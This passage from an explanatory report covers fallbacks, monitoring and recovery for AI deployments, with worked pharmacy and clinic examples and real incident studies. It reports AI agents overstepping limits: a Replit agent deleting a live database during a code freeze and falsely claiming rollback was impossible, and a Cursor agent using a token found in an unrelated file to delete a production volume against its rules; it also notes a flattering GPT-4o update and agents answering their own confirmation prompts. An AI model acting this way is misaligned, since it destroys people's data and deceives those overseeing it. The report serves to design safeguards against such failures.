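A second model is more useful for finding doubtful answers than for outvoting the first. Suppose the two models with a 1% error rate and a correlation of 0.5 process the pharmacy's 120,000 orders a year, and a pharmacist reviews every order on which they disagree. The first model makes 1,200 errors, and the second is also wrong on about 606 of those orders. If they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time, as in Kim and colleagues' data, about 364 errors go unnoticed.

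The pharmacist therefore has a chance to catch about 70% of the first model's errors by reviewing about 1,430 orders a year, or five a day. That is a large benefit for little work in a busy pharmacy, but it is not enough to prevent fatal doses. The dose check in the earlier example could miss no more than one dangerous dose in 1,200, and this check would miss almost one in three.

Simpler software makes a better dose check than a second language model. Ghanem argues that conventional programs with fixed rules don't miss the same faults a language model does, as long as the rules cover those faults. A plausible but wrong explanation has no effect on a program that compares each dose with a table of maximum doses. The program can still fail if the table is wrong or the patient's recorded weight is out of date.

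People can also be an independent check, but Ghanem points out that someone who reads the machine's answer before forming a view is no longer independent of it. A pharmacist could reduce this problem by reading the prescription and deciding on a dose before seeing the agent's dose.

### Choosing a fallback

In *Drei Stunden ohne ChatGPT, Claude und Grok*, a German article for IT professionals, Cornelißen (2026) sets three conditions for a fallback during an outage. It should run on different infrastructure, someone should have tried it beforehand, and switching to it should not require code changes. A company that stores its provider's address in a setting can switch within minutes, while one that has to release new software might lose half a day.

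Cornelißen considers running a model on the company's own hardware the most independent option and thinks a fairly modest model is enough for most everyday work. He doesn't think a three-hour outage justifies rebuilding everything around local models, which are usually weaker than hosted ones. Several other fallbacks use no language model.

| Fallback | When it works well | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
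| Another provider's model | Only the first provider is down | May share a data centre, and often shares mistakes |
| Model on the deployer's own hardware | Every outside provider is down | Usually weaker, and someone has to maintain it |
| Simpler software | Fixed rules cover the task | Can't handle unusual requests |
| Cached answers, saved from earlier requests | The right answer rarely changes | Can be out of date without any warning |
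| Reduced service | Some of the work can wait | A backlog builds up |
| Trained people | Enough staff are on duty and in practice | Much slower |

A company that uses AI to write marketing copy can usually wait out an outage, since the median incident lasted about an hour and an employee can write any urgent advertisement. The company might still want a second provider, which would cost little and, if the drafts contain no secrets, add little risk. A regulator has no good reason to require one.

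The clinic should rely mainly on its doctors, who can type their notes from a template if they have kept up the skill. A second hosted scribe would shorten some outages, but the clinic would then send patient recordings to two companies, and either could leak them. It would be safer to store the audio on the clinic's own computers until the usual scribe returns, or to use a local model for a rough transcript. Cached answers are no use because every consultation is different.

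The pharmacy needs several fallbacks because its orders vary in urgency and risk. Simple software could renew a prescription if the drug, dose and patient details had not changed and a doctor had authorised the refill. Pharmacists could process urgent orders and changes of dose by hand while the remaining routine orders waited. Cached answers might be fine for questions about opening hours but not about doses, because a doctor may have halved a patient's dose after the pharmacy saved the answer.

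During an outage, a second model could also prepare orders for a pharmacist to approve. The pharmacy should not let it change orders by itself until it has passed the same tests as the first model.

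## How quickly failures are noticed and undone

A fallback keeps a pharmacy open while its agent is down, but it doesn't correct wrong orders the agent entered before anyone noticed a problem. The harm from those orders depends largely on how soon staff find them and how many they can still reverse.

### The steps of a recovery

Suppose an update makes the agent double the dose of a blood thinner in some orders. The pharmacy has to do five things.

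| Step | What the pharmacy does | What it needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Notices that some doses have doubled | Regular checks on a sample of orders |
| Contain | Stops the agent and holds medicines that are still in the building | A way to cut off the agent's access at once |
| Restore | Returns to the earlier model and corrects the orders | A log of old and new doses |
| Repair | Calls patients who already have the wrong tablets and corrects copies of their records elsewhere | A list of who received what |
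| Learn | Adds doubled doses to its tests and its dose check | Time to review what happened |

Staff should usually contain a failure before they look for its cause. The number of wrong orders grows until they do:

wrong orders = orders per hour × share that are wrong × hours until containment

At 40 orders an hour, with one in 50 wrong, the agent creates eight wrong orders in a ten-hour day. A pharmacist who stops it within the first hour has about one to correct.

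The repair step is easy to neglect because the software looks normal again by then. A patient who took a double dose for three days may need a blood test, and a hospital that copied the dose into its own records will keep the error until somebody reports it.

### Recovery time and recovery point for the pharmacy

Suppose the agent deletes the order database at 3:00 p.m., the last backup dates from 2:30, and staff restore the database by 6:00. The recovery time is three hours, well within the nine hours the pharmacy can tolerate. The recovery point is half an hour before the failure, so the pharmacy loses changes to up to 20 orders, although it should tolerate almost no data loss.

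Wrong data is harder to recover from than missing data. If the agent starts doubling doses at 9:00 a.m. and staff notice at 3:00 p.m., the 2:30 backup contains the doubled doses too. Restoring the 9:00 backup would discard six hours of work, or 240 orders, most of them correct. With a log of every change, staff could reverse the wrong doses and keep the correct orders.

A fault can go unnoticed until every backup made before it has been deleted. *Backups*, documentation from Railway, a company that hosts software and databases, describes daily copies kept for 6 days, weekly copies for 27 and monthly copies for 89. If the pharmacy used this schedule and found a fault ten days after it began, every daily copy would contain the fault, and the newest clean weekly copy would be 10 to 17 days old. If it found the fault after three months, no clean copy would remain. The pharmacy should therefore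 base how long it keeps backups on how long a fault could go unnoticed.

### Two studies of incidents at Microsoft

Generative AI failures have been harder to notice and slower to fix than other software failures, at least at Microsoft. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared incidents in the company's generative AI services with those in its other cloud services between June 2020 and February 2024.

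| Measure | Generative AI | Other services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that people found, not monitors | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| False alarms among monitors' reports | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| Average time to mitigate an incident | 1.12 units | 0.65 units |

The generative AI incidents took about 72% longer than those in other services, though Microsoft reported the durations only in units of undisclosed length. Part of the gap may be due to how new the generative AI services were. Almost half were still in development or preview, and engineers had adapted many of their monitors from other kinds of service.

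Invalid output was the main symptom in 14.5% of the serious generative AI incidents, and users often reported it. Its cause can be hard to trace because a faulty chip, a wrong setting, a bug or a customer's misuse can all produce gibberish. Engineers often restored service without repairing the underlying fault. Code bugs caused 21.5% of the serious incidents, but engineers resolved only 7.6% with a code fix, compared with 15.2% by rolling back to an earlier version. They also worked faster when they had a written troubleshooting guide, and requiring one takes little effort.

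Later figures on detection look better. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) examined 156 serious incidents from April to June 2025 on a Microsoft platform that runs language models. Monitors caught 115 (74%) before customers reported them. About 60% began in the software that runs the model, mostly because requests timed out or the system ran out of resources. Infrastructure caused 20%, wrong model settings 16%, and operational mistakes such as bad alerts 4%.

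However, all 156 incidents came with an error code. The 74% is therefore evidence that monitors catch failures that produce error codes, but a clinic can learn almost nothing from it about how often a monitor would catch a false allergy in a fluent note.

Repairs were still slow and mostly manual. Engineers issued an urgent fix for 44 of the incidents. Another 75 needed no fix, but someone had to confirm that. *An Empirical Study of Automation Gaps in LLM Serving Systems*, a follow-up by Ranganathan, Ma and colleagues, gives a median time to mitigate of six to eight hours, depending on the month. In May, a quarter of incidents took about 49 hours or more.

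The follow-up also reports a success for automatic recovery with long requests, some of which had failed because the connection timed out while the model was still working. After engineers introduced software that kept such connections alive, one customer's timeout errors fell from 2.72% of requests in February 2025 to 0.01% in May. The researchers selected that customer and had no comparison group, though they saw similar improvements for other customers.

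Automatic recovery works best when the failure is obvious and the remedy is harmless. A pharmacy could safely let software restart a stalled agent or stop one that changes too many orders. It should not let software undo dose changes without review, because undoing one by mistake would be another dosing error.

### Faults that produced no error message

In August and September 2025, three faults made some of Claude's answers worse while the service stayed up. According to Anthropic, the first began on 5 August and sent about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for a different kind of request. Anthropic introduced two more faults in late August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other could make a model overlook the most likely next word. A routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic then made the first fault much worse, and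 in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted.

Some users complained in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from ordinary complaints until later in the month. Its tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to have later requests sent there too, so a few people got repeated bad answers while most noticed nothing. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, so strict protection of sensitive data can delay detection.

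Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began, and took about two more weeks to finish releasing the fix. A fault in 0.8% of requests would have affected about three of the pharmacy's 400 daily orders, and not all of those answers would have been wrong.

One failed request can reveal an outage, but a rise in the error rate is visible only across many answers. Suppose an update doubles the rate of wrong doses from one in 1,000 orders to two in 1,000. The pharmacy would have to check about 9,000 orders, or more than four weeks' work, to have an 80% probability of distinguishing the increase from chance. It could find out sooner by testing each new version of the model on the same few hundred difficult orders and looking for changed answers.

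OpenAI noticed a silent failure much faster. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT excessively flattering. It began returning users to the earlier version on 28 April, and the rollback took about a day. The update had done well in automated tests and in a trial with users. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for flattery and went ahead. Because people often like flattery, monitoring user satisfaction could have made this fault look like an improvement.

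OpenAI could act quickly because it still had the earlier version and the change was obvious to a very large number of users. Far fewer people would notice if a pharmacy agent confused two rare drugs. The rollback also didn't help people who had already acted on bad advice.

### A draft vocabulary for reporting recovery

Companies describe their recoveries in terms too loose to compare. *Terminology for Reporting Output Behavior Incidents in Large Language Model Services* (Gaikwad, 2026) proposes separate names for the moments when behaviour changes, a monitor signals the change, a responsible person learns of it, users get correct results again, and the operator removes its temporary fixes. The August draft is one person's submission to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. It is a work in progress, not a standard, and sets no targets.

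Gaikwad points out that companies use the abbreviation MTTR, often read as "mean time to repair", for several different intervals, and warns that average recovery times include only the incidents somebody noticed. Suppose a provider has ten faults in a year. It fixes four obvious ones in an hour each and never notices the other six, so its average is one hour. If better monitoring reveals the other six and each takes two days to fix, the average rises to 29 hours, even though customers are better off.

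A limit on repair time alone would therefore penalise a provider for better monitoring. Regulators should also ask how the provider looks for silent failures and what share of them it expects to find. Gaikwad wants operators to estimate this share. It is often impossible to establish when a silent failure began, and in those cases he wants reports to list the detection delay as unknown instead of omitting it or recording it as zero.

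### Agents that destroyed data

A missing database is easier to notice than a wrong dose, but an agent can delete one in seconds. In July 2025, a Replit coding agent deleted the live database of an application that the software investor Jason Lemkin was building with it. Lemkin had told the agent to change nothing during a code freeze, but it still had permission to change live data. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives, according to his posts at the time. The agent reported that a rollback was impossible, but Lemkin tried one and it worked. Replit then began automatically separating test databases from live ones.

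PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms, lost its live database on 24 April 2026 (AI Incident Database, *Railway API*). The fullest account is by the company's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when a login credential did not match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted the company's data. To do this, it used a token, a kind of password for software, that it had found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know it could also delete live data. The deletion took nine seconds, and Railway's system did not require confirmation.

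The agent's instructions forbade destructive commands that the user had not requested. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken. Its answer is weak evidence of why it acted, because a model can produce a plausible explanation afterwards. But the instructions had not stopped it. Crane concludes that the limits must be in the token and in the host's software, where an agent cannot ignore them.

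Railway stored ordinary backups in the same volume as the data, so PocketOS lost access to both. Crane restored a copy that was three months old. He then spent Saturday helping rental firms rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while their customers arrived to collect cars. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest.

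Railway had recovered PocketOS's data by 27 April, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, as Abdelwahab explains in the company's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

Crane says Railway offered no way to restrict a token, but Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed and Railway didn't make the choice obvious. A token limited to the test environment would probably have prevented the deletion. But most of the restrictions Abdelwahab lists limit where a token works rather than what it can do there, so Crane's complaint is still partly valid.

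The third case may not have involved AI. In October 2026, *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) relayed a claim by unnamed sources of the newspaper *Aftonbladet* that a production company had let an AI agent into its server and the agent had deleted a finished season of the Swedish reality show *The Challenge*. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that the broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed human error, with no AI involved. A backup had also failed. The raw footage survived, so editors could cut the season again, but TV4 had to move the November premiere to 2027.

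TV4 has named a cause and the sources remain anonymous, so the evidence is too weak to count the lost season as an AI failure. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* notes that there were no reports of what the alleged agent was doing on the server. A working backup would have saved the edit whether or not an AI agent deleted it.

### Recovery duties that can be scaled

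These cases suggest five requirements that a regulator or deployer could make stricter as the possible harm grows: separate backups, reversible actions, confirmation before deletion, tested rollback, and notice to those affected.

A separate backup is one that the agent cannot delete with the access it already has. A live duplicate of the database isn't enough, because the system copies deletions to it too. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) describes how Google Cloud accidentally deleted the data of a $124 billion Australian fund, with no AI involved. The fund had duplicates in another region, but a backup with a different company saved its data.

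Reversible actions leave time for someone to notice a mistake. Railway's website already delayed deletions by 48 hours, but the agent used the API, which lets other software control Railway and which deleted data immediately. Railway has since added the delay to the API. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, so a 48-hour delay would have been more than long enough. It would be too short if a shop's agent deleted something at 6 p.m. on Friday and nobody checked until 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours later.

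The delay also has to cover the kind of change the agent makes. In a Railway support thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a children's education business that had lost data inside its database asked for the same data recovery PocketOS had received. A reply explained that the cases were very different, because PocketOS's agent had deleted the whole storage volume and Railway had kept a snapshot of it. A pharmacy agent mostly changes individual orders, so the pharmacy also needs the log of old and new doses.

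To test a rollback, the pharmacy could restore last night's backup on a spare computer, time the process and check that the final order is there. Lemkin and Crane both had recoverable data but didn't know it, and they would have found out in advance if they had rehearsed. Deployers should also rehearse returning to an earlier model, if the provider still offers one, because instructions written for the new model may not work with the old one.

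To notify the people affected by a fault, a provider needs records of which requests it affected. Suppose a fault affects 0.8% of an AI scribe's notes for a month. A clinic with 20 consultations a day would write about 440 notes in that time, and about four would be affected. If the provider can identify those four, the clinic can correct them and call the patients that afternoon. Otherwise, doctors have to reread all 440, probably without the recordings. Providers should therefore have to give deployers a list of affected requests where they can produce one, separately from any incident report they must give a regulator.

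The three deployments need very different versions of these duties.

| Duty | Marketing copy | Clinical notes | Pharmacy agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate backup | Ordinary file history | Daily copy that the scribe cannot change | Continuous log and frequent copies that the agent cannot change |
| Reversible actions | Earlier drafts stay available | Signed notes keep every earlier version | Deletions wait several days, and medicines wait for dose approval |
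| Confirmation | None | Before replacing a signed note | Before any deletion, bulk change or change of dose |
| Tested rollback | Optional | Twice a year | Every month and before each model update |
| Notice | Customers who saw a false claim | Patients with a wrong note, within days | Patients and prescribers, the same day |

The intervals are judgments, and a clinic or pharmacy should shorten them if a rehearsal fails. The marketing company needs almost nothing new, since most office software already keeps old versions of documents. The pharmacy bears most of the cost because a few hours' delay in noticing a fault there could kill someone.

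### Whether confirmations become routine clicks

The usual objection to confirmations is that people stop reading them. If the pharmacy's agent asked a pharmacist to confirm all 400 orders a day, at ten seconds each, the confirmations would take more than an hour. If only one order in 1,000 were dangerous, many people would soon click without looking. Clinicians' responses to AI Consult's red alerts in Nairobi suggest that even important warnings can fail.

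The objection is much weaker if confirmations are rare. Suppose all the dangerous orders are dose changes, and there are 20 dose changes a day. If the agent asks only about dose changes, one request in 50 is dangerous, and the pharmacist has 20 decisions a day instead of 400. Deletions of whole files should be rarer still, so a request to approve one would stand out.

The pharmacy can also measure whether its staff are paying attention by adding ten wrong orders for invented patients to the queue each month, with a block to stop anyone dispensing them. If pharmacists caught 108 of the 120 in a year, the pharmacy would know that confirmation stops about 90% of such errors and could decide whether that was enough. A falling rate would be a reason to ask for fewer confirmations.

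Another weakness of confirmation prompts is that an agent may answer them itself. Prisma, a maker of database tools, used to ask users a yes-or-no question before wiping a database. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) describes this as being one keystroke from disaster. Prisma now refuses the most destructive commands from any agent it detects until a person explicitly consents, but this doesn't help if it fails to detect the agent. Crane suggests making users type the name of the volume or approve the deletion by text message or email. An agent could type the name as easily as a person, but approval by message is safer if the agent can't read the messages.

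Madden argues that better warnings are not enough and that tools should make catastrophic actions impossible to start. He is promoting a Prisma product built on this idea, but the cases support his argument. A pharmacy agent doesn't need to delete the order history, so the pharmacy should withhold that permission. If an agent does need a dangerous permission, a delayed deletion and a separate backup still protect the data after a tired pharmacist has clicked "yes".
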